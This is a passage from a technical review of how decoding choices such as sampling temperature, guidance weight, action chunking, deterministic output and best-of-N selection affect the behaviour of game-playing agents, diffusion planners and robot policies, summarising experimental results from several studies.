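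An agent that had to play its first sample would play very badly at a temperature of 3.5. The high temperature helped here because at a low temperature the model tends to repeat the same illegal move, while at a high one it samples different moves. But the filter checks only whether a move is legal, and a random legal move will sometimes give check, so some of the solutions may be luck.

### Sampling as a way to learn

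Sampling can also help an agent gather information. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, designed the Decision-Pretrained Transformer for agents that enter an unfamiliar task. In training, the network learns to predict the best action in a task from the current state and a record of earlier interactions with that task. A short record is rarely enough to determine which action is best, so the ideal prediction gives the probability that each action is the best one, given the record.

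Suppose the record contains a few pulls on two slot machines, and the network assigns the first a 70% chance of being the better one. A greedy agent pulls the first machine for as long as it looks better, so it may never find out that the second pays more. An agent that samples pulls the second machine 30% of the time and adds the results to the record. As the record grows, the probabilities move towards the better machine, and sampling gradually becomes greedy choice by itself.

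Statisticians call this strategy posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling. It is a standard way to balance exploration (trying things out) with exploitation (using what is already known). Lee, Xie and colleagues proved that their network does posterior sampling under certain assumptions. They sampled actions when the agent could collect its own data and chose them greedily when it had to act on a fixed record. On problems like the slot machines, the sampling agent explored about as efficiently as algorithms designed for the purpose.

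At T = 1, this agent tries each action with a probability equal to the probability that the action is best. At T = 0.5, it would try the second machine only 16% of the time. The lower temperature might earn more reward over the first few pulls, but T = 1 might earn more over thousands. The two chess studies would not detect this long-run benefit, because a chess network with fixed weights learns nothing from the moves it samples.

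### Testing the explanations

How much could the concentration of the base distribution explain? If a model puts nearly all its probability on one action, temperature has little left to change. The original Chessformer had an average entropy of 1.69 nats per move, about as much randomness as an even choice among five moves, and it gained 361 points from the adaptive temperature. Self-play without any control on exploration produced a far more concentrated network, at 0.22 nats, and its twin with the adaptive temperature was only 11 points stronger. (The twins also trained separately, so the comparison is rough.)

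Average concentration isn't enough to explain the results, however. One of the other versions in *Beyond Search-Imitation* had an entropy of 1.52 nats, nearly as high as the original network's, and still beat it by 585 points when both sampled at T = 1. The difference probably depends on where the randomness falls. Choosing freely among five good opening moves is harmless, but even a small probability of a blunder in a critical position does harm. That would agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that low temperature helps a lot in a few positions.

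Compounding errors could also explain why sampling hurts, because an agent that samples a bad action may end up in a situation it can't recover from. Longer tasks offer more chances for that, but sampling didn't do the most damage on LIBERO-Long, which suggests that length isn't the main factor. Going from greedy decoding to T = 1 lowered π0-FAST's score by 4.1 points on LIBERO-Long, 9.6 on the group that varies the layout of objects and 10.2 on the group that varies the goal. OpenVLA gained 2.0 points on the long tasks.

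Whether an agent can undo its mistakes is a better guide to how much randomness hurts it than the number of steps it takes. A chess blunder can lose a piece permanently, whereas a robot arm that drifts slightly off course can often correct itself when it next observes the scene. Greedy decoding may even leave a robot repeating a failed grasp, like the stuck agent in the earlier example, which could explain why OpenVLA does no worse with some randomness. None of these experiments tested that directly.

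The best explanation for why a very high temperature can help is that a later step selects or revises the actions. Fauber's chess model kept improving up to T = 3.5, with a program that could reject an illegal move and try again. Liang and colleagues' model can blank out a doubtful token and fill it in again, which may help it tolerate T = 1.

Changing the decoder cannot give a model an ability it lacks. In a version of LIBERO-Long that swaps the positions of objects, OpenVLA succeeded in 0% of episodes with greedy decoding, sampling at T = 1, top-k and top-p.

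### What a success rate leaves out

Two decoders with similar success rates can fail on different episodes. OpenVLA failed in 24.3% of LIBERO episodes under greedy decoding and in 23.3% at T = 1. These rates are consistent with the two decoders failing on nearly the same episodes or on entirely different ones, so changing the decoder could change the outcome in anywhere from 1% to 48% of episodes.

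A success rate also does not distinguish a gripper that closes on empty air from one that knocks a mug off the table. If a higher temperature produced fewer of the first failure and more of the second, the success rate might not change. To detect this, researchers would have to classify failures by type and compare the decoders on the same starting situations.

Rare failures are harder still to measure. If a dangerous movement never occurs in 500 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per episode. Temperature changes the odds of unlikely actions most, as in the earlier example of an agent whose harmful action had a 2% probability. A temperature sweep can therefore show a flat success rate while the risk of such an action changes severalfold.

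## Experiments that vary guidance strength in diffusion planners

An operator can raise a diffusion planner's guidance weight to push its plans harder towards a high return or a goal, without retraining the network. In simulated tasks, weights somewhat above the level of ordinary conditioning have usually improved results, and much higher ones have sometimes made them worse. But in a comparison based on more than 6,000 trained models, agents did better on most tasks without guidance, as long as they generated many plans and selected one.

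### How guidance enters a denoising step

At each step, a diffusion network predicts the noise $\epsilon(x_k)$ in a noisy plan $x_k$. The predicted noise is proportional to the negative gradient of the noisy plan's log-probability, so a program can steer the plan by adding another gradient.

Diffuser's method, called classifier guidance, uses the return J that its second network predicts for the noisy plan. The program replaces the predicted noise with

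$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_k) - w\,\sigma_k\,\nabla J(x_k),$$

where $\sigma_k$ reflects how much noise remains. The aim is to multiply the base probability of each finished plan x by $e^{wJ(x)}$, which is an exponential value tilt. With w = 0, the return has no influence. No other weight has a fixed meaning, because counting rewards in cents instead of dollars would have the same effect as multiplying w by 100.

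Decision Diffuser's method is called classifier-free guidance. During training, Ajay and colleagues hid the condition y from the network 25% of the time, so that one network learned both of the predictions that the method combines:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_k) + w\,\big[\epsilon(x_k, y) - \epsilon(x_k)\big].$$

Suppose that for one number in the plan, the network predicts noise of 1 without the condition and 3 with it. A guidance weight of 0 gives the first prediction and a weight of 1 gives the second. Any weight above 1 extrapolates beyond both, so a weight of 1.5 gives 4 and a weight of 3 gives 7. Ajay and colleagues used weights between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the task.

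Extrapolation can also magnify errors. At w = 3, the formula equals three times the conditional prediction minus twice the unconditional one. If both predictions are 0.1 too high, the result is also 0.1 too high, but if one is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the result is off by 0.5. This may partly explain why Frans and colleagues generally got better results from one network for both predictions than from two separate networks, since a single network is more likely to make the same error in both. Their own explanation is that the two predictions share representations.

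The formula can also combine several conditions by adding up the differences between each conditional prediction and the unconditional one. Ajay and colleagues trained Decision Diffuser on recordings in which a four-legged robot used one gait at a time. When they switched on the conditions for bounding and pacing together, the generated movement alternated between the two gaits, spending about 60% of the time in one and 38% in the other. Guidance can therefore produce combinations that no recording contains. If the conditions contradict each other, the resulting behaviour is incoherent.

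### Why the sampler misses its target

A sampler applies the exponent w separately at every noise level, so its output can differ a good deal from the intended distribution even if the network makes no errors.

Suppose a robot's recorded turns follow a bell curve with an average of 0 degrees and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The good turns among them follow one with an average of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. For w = 3, the table compares the intended distribution with the output of a deterministic sampler that has perfect noise predictions and takes very small steps.

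| | Average turn | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Good turns in the data (w = 1) | 10° | 5° |
| Intended at w = 3 | 12° | 3.2° |
| Sampled at w = 3 | 15° | 1.25° |

The sampler turns too far and varies its turns too little. Good turns have a narrower spread than turns in general, but strong noise in the early steps obscures this difference. If the two spreads were equal, the correct tilt would move the average turn to 30 degrees, so the early steps push towards 30. The later steps pull the turn only part of the way back.

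A policy that lists the probability of every action doesn't have this problem, because there are no noise levels. The program can calculate the action probabilities with and without the condition, apply the exponent and rescale, and the result matches the formula exactly. But guidance can still amplify errors in small probabilities. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.001% without an instruction and 0.1% with it. Guidance raises its probability to 9% at w = 2 and 91% at w = 3. If the unconditional figure was slightly too low, which is hard to rule out for such a rare action, the agent could do something that the instruction barely suggests.

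### Raising the weight step by step

Frans and colleagues studied the effect of w most directly. Their method, CFGRL, applies classifier-free guidance to the next action instead of a whole plan. In one set of experiments, they used goals as the condition and tested 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The agent received camera images in seven tasks and exact positions and joint angles in the other 17.

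Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL at w = 3 with ordinary goal-conditioned cloning, which corresponds to w = 1, and with cloning the recorded actions while ignoring the goal, which corresponds to w = 0. The table shows success rates in per cent, first averaged over each group of tasks and then for three individual tasks.

| Task | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks with exact state | 2.7 | 19.4 | 24.4 |
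| Average of 7 tasks with images | 2.3 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| Point robot, giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Moving one cube, with images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Point robot, maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |

On the 17 tasks with exact state, raising the guidance weight from 0, which ignores the goal, to 1 added about 17 points, and raising it from 1 to 3 added another 5. A weight of 3 beat a weight of 1 on 17 of the 24 tasks, lost on three and tied on four, though many of the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

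Strong guidance had larger effects, good and bad, in two-level agents, in which one network proposes an intermediate goal and another chooses actions to reach it. Frans and colleagues guided both levels at w = 3. This raised the success rate from 23% to 64% for a simulated humanoid in a medium-sized maze, but lowered it from 75% to 57% for a point robot in a large maze.

The agents at w = 0 and w = 1 in these comparisons are separate baselines, so training could account for some of the differences. Frans and colleagues therefore also plotted performance against w for all 17 tasks with exact state. Success generally rises with w, but on some tasks it falls again beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues suggest that it falls because the policy has moved too far from the training data. The fall could also have a mathematical explanation, since a stronger tilt can lower the return even when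 every advantage is exact.

In most older methods, the setting that balances reward against staying close to the data is fixed during training, so each new value requires another training run. CFGRL needs only one trained network, and anyone who runs it can change the balance during decoding by adjusting the guidance weight.

### A weight that should have had no effect

Some of the CFGRL experiments used only a yes/no label, which marks an action as good if its estimated advantage is zero or more. In theory, all positive guidance weights then give the same policy, but Frans and colleagues found that raising the weight could still improve performance.

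The noise probably explains this. A finished action is either good or bad, but a noisy one could have come from either kind. Suppose one noisy action has a 90% chance of having come from a good action, and another has a 60% chance. At w = 1, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.5. At w = 3, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. A higher weight therefore pushes actions away from the border between good and bad, although this does not follow from the formula for finished actions.

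This error may even be useful, because an action whose estimated advantage is barely above zero could easily have a true advantage below zero. Avoiding such actions would protect the agent from some of the mistakes in the labels. Frans and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and network errors could also make w matter.

Calling w a measure of how much the agent values good actions is therefore a little misleading, because in these experiments w also changed which good actions the agent preferred. The label contained no information about that preference.

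### How much randomness to leave in

Guidance is only one of the settings that shape a denoised plan. Decision Diffuser adds a little fresh noise after each step, and the program multiplies the variance of that noise by a factor α. The same factor applies to the noise from which the plan starts, so at α = 0 the sampler always makes the same plan in the same situation. Ajay and colleagues tried three values on Hopper, with a model trained on a mixture of medium and expert play:

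| α | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104.3 ± 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 111.8 ± 1.6 |
| 1 | 107.1 ± 3.5 |

If the margins are standard errors, as in the paper's main results, the gap between α = 0 and α = 0.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce, but the gap between α = 0.5 and α = 1 is not. Some randomness therefore helped on this dataset, but there is only weak evidence that half the normal variance is better than all of it. Ajay and colleagues also found that returns varied more at α = 1, which is a drawback when consistent behaviour is needed.

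Ajay and colleagues call this low-temperature sampling. Like a lower temperature in a token-by-token model, a lower α keeps the agent closer to typical plans. They combine it with guidance to extract the best behaviour in the data, because the recordings include mediocre play and a return-conditioned model can still generate mediocre plans. They did not vary α and the guidance weight w together, so the best α could be different at another value of w.

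The number of denoising steps had little effect on performance over a wide range. With all 100 steps, Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds to choose one action for Hopper. To use fewer steps, Ajay and colleagues added a limited amount of noise to the previous plan and denoised it again. With 40 steps, planning took 0.48 seconds and performance did not drop. With 20 steps, it took 0.21 seconds and performance dropped very little. With five steps, it took 0.06 seconds and the score fell by less than 20%.

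### Guidance towards luck

Ajay and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that can reveal optimism bias, because they added randomness to the task. A simulated gripper had to push a block to a target, and at each step a random action could replace the one the method selected. They trained every method separately for each level of randomness.

| Chance of a random action | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | Conservative Q-learning |
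|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| 5% | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| 10% | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| 15% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 |

The figures are success rates in per cent. Random actions make the task harder for every method, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the overall decline. Decision Diffuser starts with a lead of about 12 points but loses it by the time one action in ten is random. Ajay and colleagues attribute its decline to conditioning on returns, which can't distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes.

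That explanation fits the mathematics, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Diffuser also steers towards high returns, and it declined at about the same rate as conservative Q-learning, which doesn't use return conditioning. The experiment didn't vary the guidance weight either. If luck is the problem, a higher weight should make it worse. Running the same trained models at several weights would be a simple way to test this.

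### When the push is too strong

*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) steers an existing robot policy with pictures of desired and undesired outcomes, without changing the policy's weights. A separate network predicts how the scene will eventually look after a given action sequence. At each denoising step, guidance pushes the actions towards outcomes that resemble the desired pictures and away from those that resemble the undesired ones. On a simulated desk with drawers, switches and a cabinet, guidance made the target behaviour 8.7 times as frequent as under the unguided policy, with an average success rate of 70%.

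Du and Song, citing earlier work, warn that stronger guidance can produce jerky or even incoherent movements. This happens because strong guidance can turn a partly denoised action sequence into one unlike any the policy network received in training. The network's next noise prediction is then unreliable and moves the sequence further from the training data, so errors build up over the remaining steps.

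Their remedy, also from earlier work, is to repeat each denoising step several times before going on to the next noise level. At each repetition, the policy network can bring the movement back towards something typical. Du and Song report that this allows stronger guidance without spoiling the movements. The number of repetitions is therefore another decoder setting, and a guidance weight that works with several repetitions may spoil the movements with only one.

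Amin and colleagues give a similar warning about their robot policy, π∗0.6. They found that high guidance weights can push actions to the edge of the range the model has learned, which can make the robot's movements too aggressive. They report this as an observation and don't give a sweep over weights, so the weight at which it begins is unknown.

The reward could partly explain the aggressive movements. The robot loses a point for every time step until it finishes, so actions with a high advantage tend to save time. If good actions in the data are somewhat faster than average, guidance at w = 3 would extrapolate towards even faster movements. The turning robot example shows how a sampler can overshoot in this way even with perfect predictions.

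Amin and colleagues mostly avoid strong guidance by being stricter about which actions count as good. Frans and colleagues set the bar at an advantage of zero. For π∗0.6, an action has to exceed a threshold that differs between tasks:

1. During the first stage of training, about 30% of the demonstrations for each task pass the threshold.
2. When the team trains the policy further on its own attempts, about 40% usually pass.
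3. For folding T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% pass, because the policy trained on demonstrations was reliable but slow.

At run time, the policy receives the label "positive", normally with a guidance weight of 1. The team raises the weight to a moderate value, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where this helps.

A strict threshold and a high weight both favour better actions, but the threshold selects from movements that a robot or its human operator really made, while a weight above 1 extrapolates from them. The threshold is harder to change, because it is part of the training data and a new value requires more training. Amin and colleagues give another reason to prefer the threshold, which is that guidance applied during denoising doesn't affect the part of π∗0.6's output that is produced as tokens.

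The main results for π∗0.6 use a guidance weight of 1, at which the policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry. They don't measure how it behaves with stronger guidance, so these success rates may not apply if an operator raises the weight to make the robot faster.

### Selection instead of guidance

Guidance changes a plan during denoising, whereas best-of-N selection compares plans after denoising is finished. Selection has a practical advantage over classifier guidance because its network only has to score clean plans, while a network used for classifier guidance has to estimate the return of plans that are still mostly noise.

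Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, for which they trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models. They searched for the best combination of design choices, partly by grid search and partly by hand, then changed the components of the best planner, Diffusion Veteran, one at a time. By default, Diffusion Veteran generates 50 plans and selects one using a critic, a network trained to predict returns.

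The main tests used nine D4RL datasets from three environments. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm does a series of kitchen tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot moves through a maze, and in Maze2D a simple point does. The researchers also varied the stride, which is the number of time steps between one state in a plan and the next. The table gives the average score in each environment at the best stride for each decoder, over 500 episodes per dataset.

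| Decoder | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among unguided plans | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |
| Classifier guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 |
| Unguided, no selection | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 |

Selection scored highest by a wide margin in both maze tasks and second-highest in the kitchen task. Classifier guidance scored slightly below plain sampling in the kitchen task, and classifier-free guidance scored 11 points below it in AntMaze.

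Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results. Lu and colleagues tuned the guidance weight for each task, from 0.001 to 10 for classifier guidance and from 1 to 6 for classifier-free guidance. They also tuned the target return for classifier-free guidance, because always targeting the highest return in the data could produce unrealistic or unstable plans. Selection did not need such tuning.

The comparison also favours selection because Diffusion Veteran, which uses selection, was the best design found in a search over complete designs. Its other components may therefore suit selection better than they suit guidance. The comparison with classifier-free guidance also isn't purely about decoding, since that method needs a network trained with returns as a condition, whereas selection, classifier guidance and plain sampling can all use the same unconditional planner.

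### How the decoder compares with the network

Lu and colleagues varied many components, so their results show how much the decoder matters relative to other choices. One of their largest changes was replacing the planner's transformer with a U-Net, an older type of network that most earlier diffusion planners used. The figures below are for a stride of 4 in the kitchen and 15 in the mazes.

| Planner | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
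|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with selection | 83.8 | 79.4 | 163.6 |
| U-Net with selection | 24.6 | 81.1 | 155.2 |
| Transformer with classifier guidance | 59.9 | 43.7 | 107.4 |
| Transformer with classifier-free guidance | 83.8 | 31.9 | 93.5 |
| Transformer, unguided, no selection | 52.0 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

The type of network mattered more than the decoder in the kitchen, but in both mazes the decoder mattered far more and changing the network made little difference. A study that compared two networks in AntMaze using a different decoder for each could easily credit the network with an improvement that came from the decoder.

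The stride can change which decoder is better. At a stride of 5 in AntMaze, selection averaged 29.6 and plain sampling 41.4. In one of the large mazes, selection succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.8% for plain sampling. Choosing the best of 50 plans should not be worse than taking one at random, so the critic seems to have given high scores to plans that failed when the robot carried them out. At a stride of 25, selection succeeded 80.0% of the time in the same maze.

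Classifier-free guidance was even more erratic. On the largest Maze2D maze, it scored 15.1, 29.6, 174.6 and 42.0 at strides of 1, 5, 15 and 25, while selection stayed between 168.2 and 203.6. Testing only a stride of 15 would make the two decoders look fairly close.

### Does the quality of the data decide it?

Lu and colleagues propose that selection works best when the dataset contains plenty of near-optimal behaviour. They plotted the returns in each dataset and found many high returns in the maze data, whereas most returns in the kitchen data were well below the best.

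If 5% of a model's plans are good, the chance of at least one good plan among 50 is 92%. If only 0.1% are good, the chance is about 5%, and even a perfect critic would usually have no good plan to select. Guidance moves each plan towards the condition, so it doesn't rely on a good plan appearing by chance. Du and Song likewise argue that selection works poorly for behaviours that are rare in the original policy, while guidance can produce them in a single denoising run.

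Three environments are too few to establish the rule, and AntMaze fits it less clearly. Lu and colleagues left failed runs out of the AntMaze plot because those runs all have zero return. Most of the recorded runs fail, so the plot makes the data look better than it is. AntMaze may still fit the explanation, because selection needs only a small share of good plans.

A further experiment offers a better test, because it varies the quality of the data within the same tasks. Lu and colleagues used a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, turns a pen and moves a ball. Each task had a dataset from an expert policy and a weaker one that mixed human demonstrations with the attempts of an imitator. Averaging their results over the four tasks gives the following scores:

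| Decoder | Expert data | Weaker data |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 115.4 | 23.6 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 111.7 | 23.8 |
| Classifier guidance | 107.4 | 16.6 |
| Unguided, no selection | 105.5 | 16.3 |

Selection leads on the expert data and ties with classifier-free guidance on the weaker data, as the explanation predicts. Individual tasks don't all follow this pattern. With expert data, classifier-free guidance scored higher at turning the pen (128.2 to 122.2), while selection scored higher at hammering (125.8 to 106.7).

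More tuning can also close the gap. Lu and colleagues ran Decision Diffuser on the same eight datasets and tried 35 combinations of guidance weight and target return for each. With the best combination for each dataset, Decision Diffuser averaged 71.2, slightly above the 69.5 of Diffusion Veteran, which used one setting throughout. Taking the best of 35 results tends to overstate performance, so the two are probably about equal. Someone who can test many settings before using an agent might reasonably choose either method, but selection is safer for someone who can't.

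Lu and colleagues suggest that classifier-free guidance is hard to tune in these tasks because the target return stays fixed throughout an episode, while the achievable return changes as the agent makes progress. A target that is realistic at the start may be impossible near the end. They say this may also explain why classifier-free guidance isn't clearly better than classifier guidance here, although it generally is for images.

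Lu and colleagues measured only total return, and they acknowledge that this could hide differences in reliability and safety. In AntMaze, for example, a robot that scrapes along the walls gets the same score as one that walks through the middle if both reach the target.

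## Trials on robot policies: starting noise, sample selection and deterministic output

Robot policies that use diffusion or flow matching have several settings besides guidance that change their behaviour without retraining. Most of these policies output an action chunk, which is a short block of future movements. The settings determine how the policy generates the chunk and how much of it the robot carries out. In one simulated trial, switching to a fast deterministic decoder raised a policy's success rate from 53% to 80.5%. But in another study, a deterministic decoder failed every time in a scene where the robot had to go around an obstacle.

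These policies generate a chunk much as Diffuser generates a plan. They start with random numbers, called the starting noise, and remove noise step by step. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the sampler adds fresh noise after every step except the last, and the robot executes the first few actions before replanning. Without fresh noise, reusing the same starting noise makes the policy deterministic, and drawing several sets of starting noise gives several chunks to compare.

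### How much of a chunk to execute

Replanning after every action lets a robot react quickly, but it can also make the robot switch between plans. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a post on the left and half on the right. While the robot is still in front of the post, each new chunk of actions is equally likely to pass it on either side, and the chance that five chunks in a row pass on the same side is 1 in 16. A robot that executes a whole chunk sticks to one side, but it can't respond if the post moves.

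*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this trade-off in a small simulation. A demonstrator moved along a line of 11 positions and paused for several steps in the middle. A policy that receives little history can't determine how long it has already paused, unless the whole pause falls within one chunk. When every move worked, a policy that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses exactly. The best number of actions to execute before replanning fell to five when 20% of moves failed at random, and to one when 40% failed.

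They found a similar pattern in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy, VQ-BeT, generates its chunks with a transformer instead of by denoising. The table gives success rates in per cent as they added more noise to the robot's movements.

| Decoder | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute the chunk, then replan | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
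| Replan after every action | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Replan after every action, with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Bidirectional Decoding draws several chunks at every step and favours the one closest to the chunk it chose before. With 16 chunks, at least one will almost certainly pass the post on the same side as the last plan. The method also favours chunks that resemble the policy's other samples and differ from those of a weaker copy of the policy saved early in training, so it needs a second set of weights.

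Across seven simulated tasks with diffusion policies, Bidirectional Decoding improved success by 32% in relative terms over replanning after every action with a single sample. But that baseline isn't always the best simple alternative. In Push-T without added noise, executing the chunk before replanning did better than Bidirectional Decoding with constant replanning.

### Deterministic output and delay

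A slow neural network also affects behaviour, because the robot must either wait for the next chunk or keep following the old one. Chen (2026) studied this in *Same Path, Less Time*, using the simulated LIBERO tasks with SmolVLA and π0.5, another vision-language-action model. Each action lasts 50 milliseconds. With ten denoising steps, SmolVLA takes 206 milliseconds to produce a chunk, which Chen rounded up to a delay of five actions. The delay for π0.5 is three actions.

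Chen compared two decoders. One starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps. The other starts from all zeros and takes a single step, so the same observation always produces the same action chunk. Chen ran both at normal speed and under timing rules that let the arm move faster than in the demonstrations, except while the gripper opens or closes. The table shows success rates in per cent, from 200 episodes per setting for SmolVLA and 400 for π0.5.

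| Policy and timing | Sampled, ten steps | Deterministic, one step |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, faster | 53.0 | 80.5 |
| SmolVLA, normal speed | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| π0.5, faster | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| π0.5, normal speed | 95.0 | 96.8 |

With the faster timing, SmolVLA gained 27.5 points (margin of error 7.5 points). The change for π0.5 is small enough to be due to chance.

Chen attributes SmolVLA's gain to fewer jumps between successive plans. Sampled decoding draws new noise at every replan, so the planned path can change even when the scene has not. In one episode, the arm reached the target area and then moved back and forth until time ran out.

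Drawing a fresh sample can double the expected squared error compared with using the average plan. Let v be the variance of the remaining movement across the policy's possible plans. If the reference is one plan drawn at random from the policy, the expected squared error is v for the average plan and 2v for a second random plan. The measured movements also fit this explanation. With the faster timing, deterministic decoding reduced jerk, a measure of abrupt changes in the commands, by 52% for SmolVLA but only 10% for π0.5.

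But the deterministic decoder was also faster, and Chen acknowledges that the comparison combines the effects of determinism and speed. Going from ten steps to one cut SmolVLA's delay from five actions to one, and π0.5's from three to two.

Another of Chen's results suggests that delay explains much of the difference. With ten-step sampling at normal speed and no delay, SmolVLA succeeded 75.0% of the time. Removing the delay recovered 15 of the 19 points separating the two decoders, even though the plans were still random.

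Delay and randomness probably make each other worse. When a chunk arrives late, the program skips the part that the robot should already have completed. This works only if the old and new plans roughly match over that part, and random plans have more time to diverge when the delay is long. A ten-step sampler with fixed starting noise would help separate the effects of delay and randomness, because it would be deterministic but slow. Chen suggests this sampler for scenes with several possible routes, but didn't include it in the comparison.

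Skipping the outdated actions at the start of each chunk mattered far more for π0.5 than deterministic output did. When the program ran each new chunk from its first action, the robot repeated movements it had already made, and success fell from 93.5% to 71.0%.

Real-time chunking is meant to prevent jumps between chunks. It keeps the robot moving during inference and guides each new chunk to agree with the old one. In Chen's tests, this made inference take 1.79 times as long, and π0.5 succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% when the program just switched to the new chunk.

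Chen's results seem to conflict with *Fewer Steps, Better Actions*, where SmolVLA succeeded only 35.0% of the time with one denoising step. Chen's one-step decoder could have benefited from starting from zeros and from having the delay counted, and differences in the tasks or trained weights could also matter. The number of denoising steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting noise and the delay.

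### When the middle route is blocked

In theory, a single denoising step from pure noise gives the average of all the chunks the policy might produce. Real networks only approximate this, and Chen found that the one-step output was further from the average than a typical sample, so the benefit for SmolVLA probably didn't come from averaging. Chen also warns that averaging can be dangerous, because the average of two routes around an obstacle goes through it.

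In *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a policy that can switch between a median action and a random one without retraining. For each number in an action, the network predicts 21 quantiles. The median is the value that the demonstrated action should fall below half the time, and the other quantiles describe how widely the action varies. The robot executes the median by default, but the program can instead draw a random rank, such as 0.43, and use the value at that rank.

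On the LIBERO-Long tasks, staying close to the median worked best. Narrowing the range of ranks from 0.1–0.9 to 0.4–0.6 raised success from 93.0% to 99.6%, over 1,000 episodes per setting. Using the median alone gave 98.6%. The gain from narrowing the range is far too large to be chance, but the one-point lead over the median is less certain because the narrow range was the best of more than a dozen settings.

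Both decoders were less random than these ranges suggest, because Wang and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.35, which pulls the ranks towards the middle. Under their formula, about two-thirds of the ranks fall between 0.39 and 0.61 for the wide range, and between 0.47 and 0.53 for the narrow one. So even fairly small departures from the median made the robot fail more often.

The median did much worse in a scene with an obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained the network on two demonstrations of putting a can of soup in a basket. Both began from identical camera images, but one went left on the way to the can and the other went right. The researchers then placed a box in the middle, recorded two new demonstrations and retrained the network. The table gives success rates in per cent.

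| Decoder | No obstacle | Box in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 0 |
| Sampling, all ranks equally likely | 92 | 6 |
| Sampling, favouring ranks where the predicted values cluster | 95 | 13 |

Without the box, a route between the two demonstrations works, and sampling only adds a chance of error. With the box there, the median never succeeds, while sampling sometimes produces a movement far enough to one side. The better decoder therefore depends on the scene, and a developer who tested only the open one would pick the decoder that always fails in the other. (Each column compares decoders on the same weights, but the two columns use different networks, so the drop between them isn't purely due to the box.)

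Sampling was still a poor way to avoid the box. Limiting the ranks to 0.2–0.8 gave the highest success rate, 15%, while 0.4–0.6 gave 3%. With 100 episodes per setting, some of the differences between samplers could be chance. The median's result doesn't vary by chance, because a deterministic policy in a fixed starting state repeats the same run every time.

Part of the difficulty is that the network predicts each number in an action separately. A detour needs sideways and forward movements from the same route, but separate random ranks could mix movements from two routes. The samplers in the table use one rank for all six movement numbers. They also change the rank gradually between chunks, so the robot is less likely to switch sides each time it replans.

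### Comparing samples before acting

Best-of-N selection uses the randomness between chunks instead of removing it. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small verifier network on records of a frozen π0.5 policy's successes and failures. The verifier estimates how likely the task is to succeed if the robot executes the first eight actions of a chunk and then carries on as usual. At each replan, the program draws two chunks and executes the one with the higher estimate.

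On four simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 78.8% of the time with one sample, 77.5% when the program chose between two at random, and 82.3% with the verifier, over 600 episodes each. Choosing at random between two samples is equivalent to drawing one, so the 1.3-point gap must be due to chance. The verifier's gain of 3.5 points over a single sample isn't much larger, so the simulated result is fairly weak evidence by itself.

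The verifier added little delay, raising the median time per replan from 681 to 718 milliseconds. Hsieh and colleagues also had GPT-5 and GPT-6 choose between the two chunks. Each replan then took about 28 seconds with GPT-5 and 7 seconds with GPT-6, and neither model had a higher success rate than the small verifier. Delays that long would make them impractical for many tasks with moving objects.

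*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MG-Select, a method for choosing among candidate chunks without a second network. It works with policies that write chunks as tokens. MG-Select runs the policy again with some of the input hidden, such as the instruction, and measures the KL divergence between the two sets of token probabilities. A large divergence means that the hidden input strongly affected the prediction, which Jang and colleagues treat as a sign of confidence. The program executes the candidate with the highest total divergence.

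In tests of π0-FAST on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, using MG-Select to choose among four candidates raised average success from 40.2% under greedy decoding to 43.7% when the policy had learned from 100 demonstrations per task. The gain was 1.1 points with 30 demonstrations and 0.1 with 300.

The paper's larger headline gains also include extra training, in which the network practises with hidden inputs. A fairer measure of selection compares decoders after that training:

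| Decoder | Average success |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.7% |
| One sample | 43.8% |
| Most likely of four samples | 46.8% |
| MG-Select, four samples | 48.1% |

Most of the 4.3-point gain over a single sample came from having four samples to choose from, since picking the most likely one already added 3.0 points.

MG-Select's lead also depends on details that the researchers tuned on these tasks. The version in the table sums the divergence over the first five tokens. Summing over all the tokens gave 44.5%, and using only the first gave 44.1%, about the same as a single sample. The divergence at the first token can't distinguish the candidates, because the network predicts that token before they differ. Drawing more candidates didn't reliably help, with 46.1% for 16 and 48.4% for 64.

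### Choosing the starting noise

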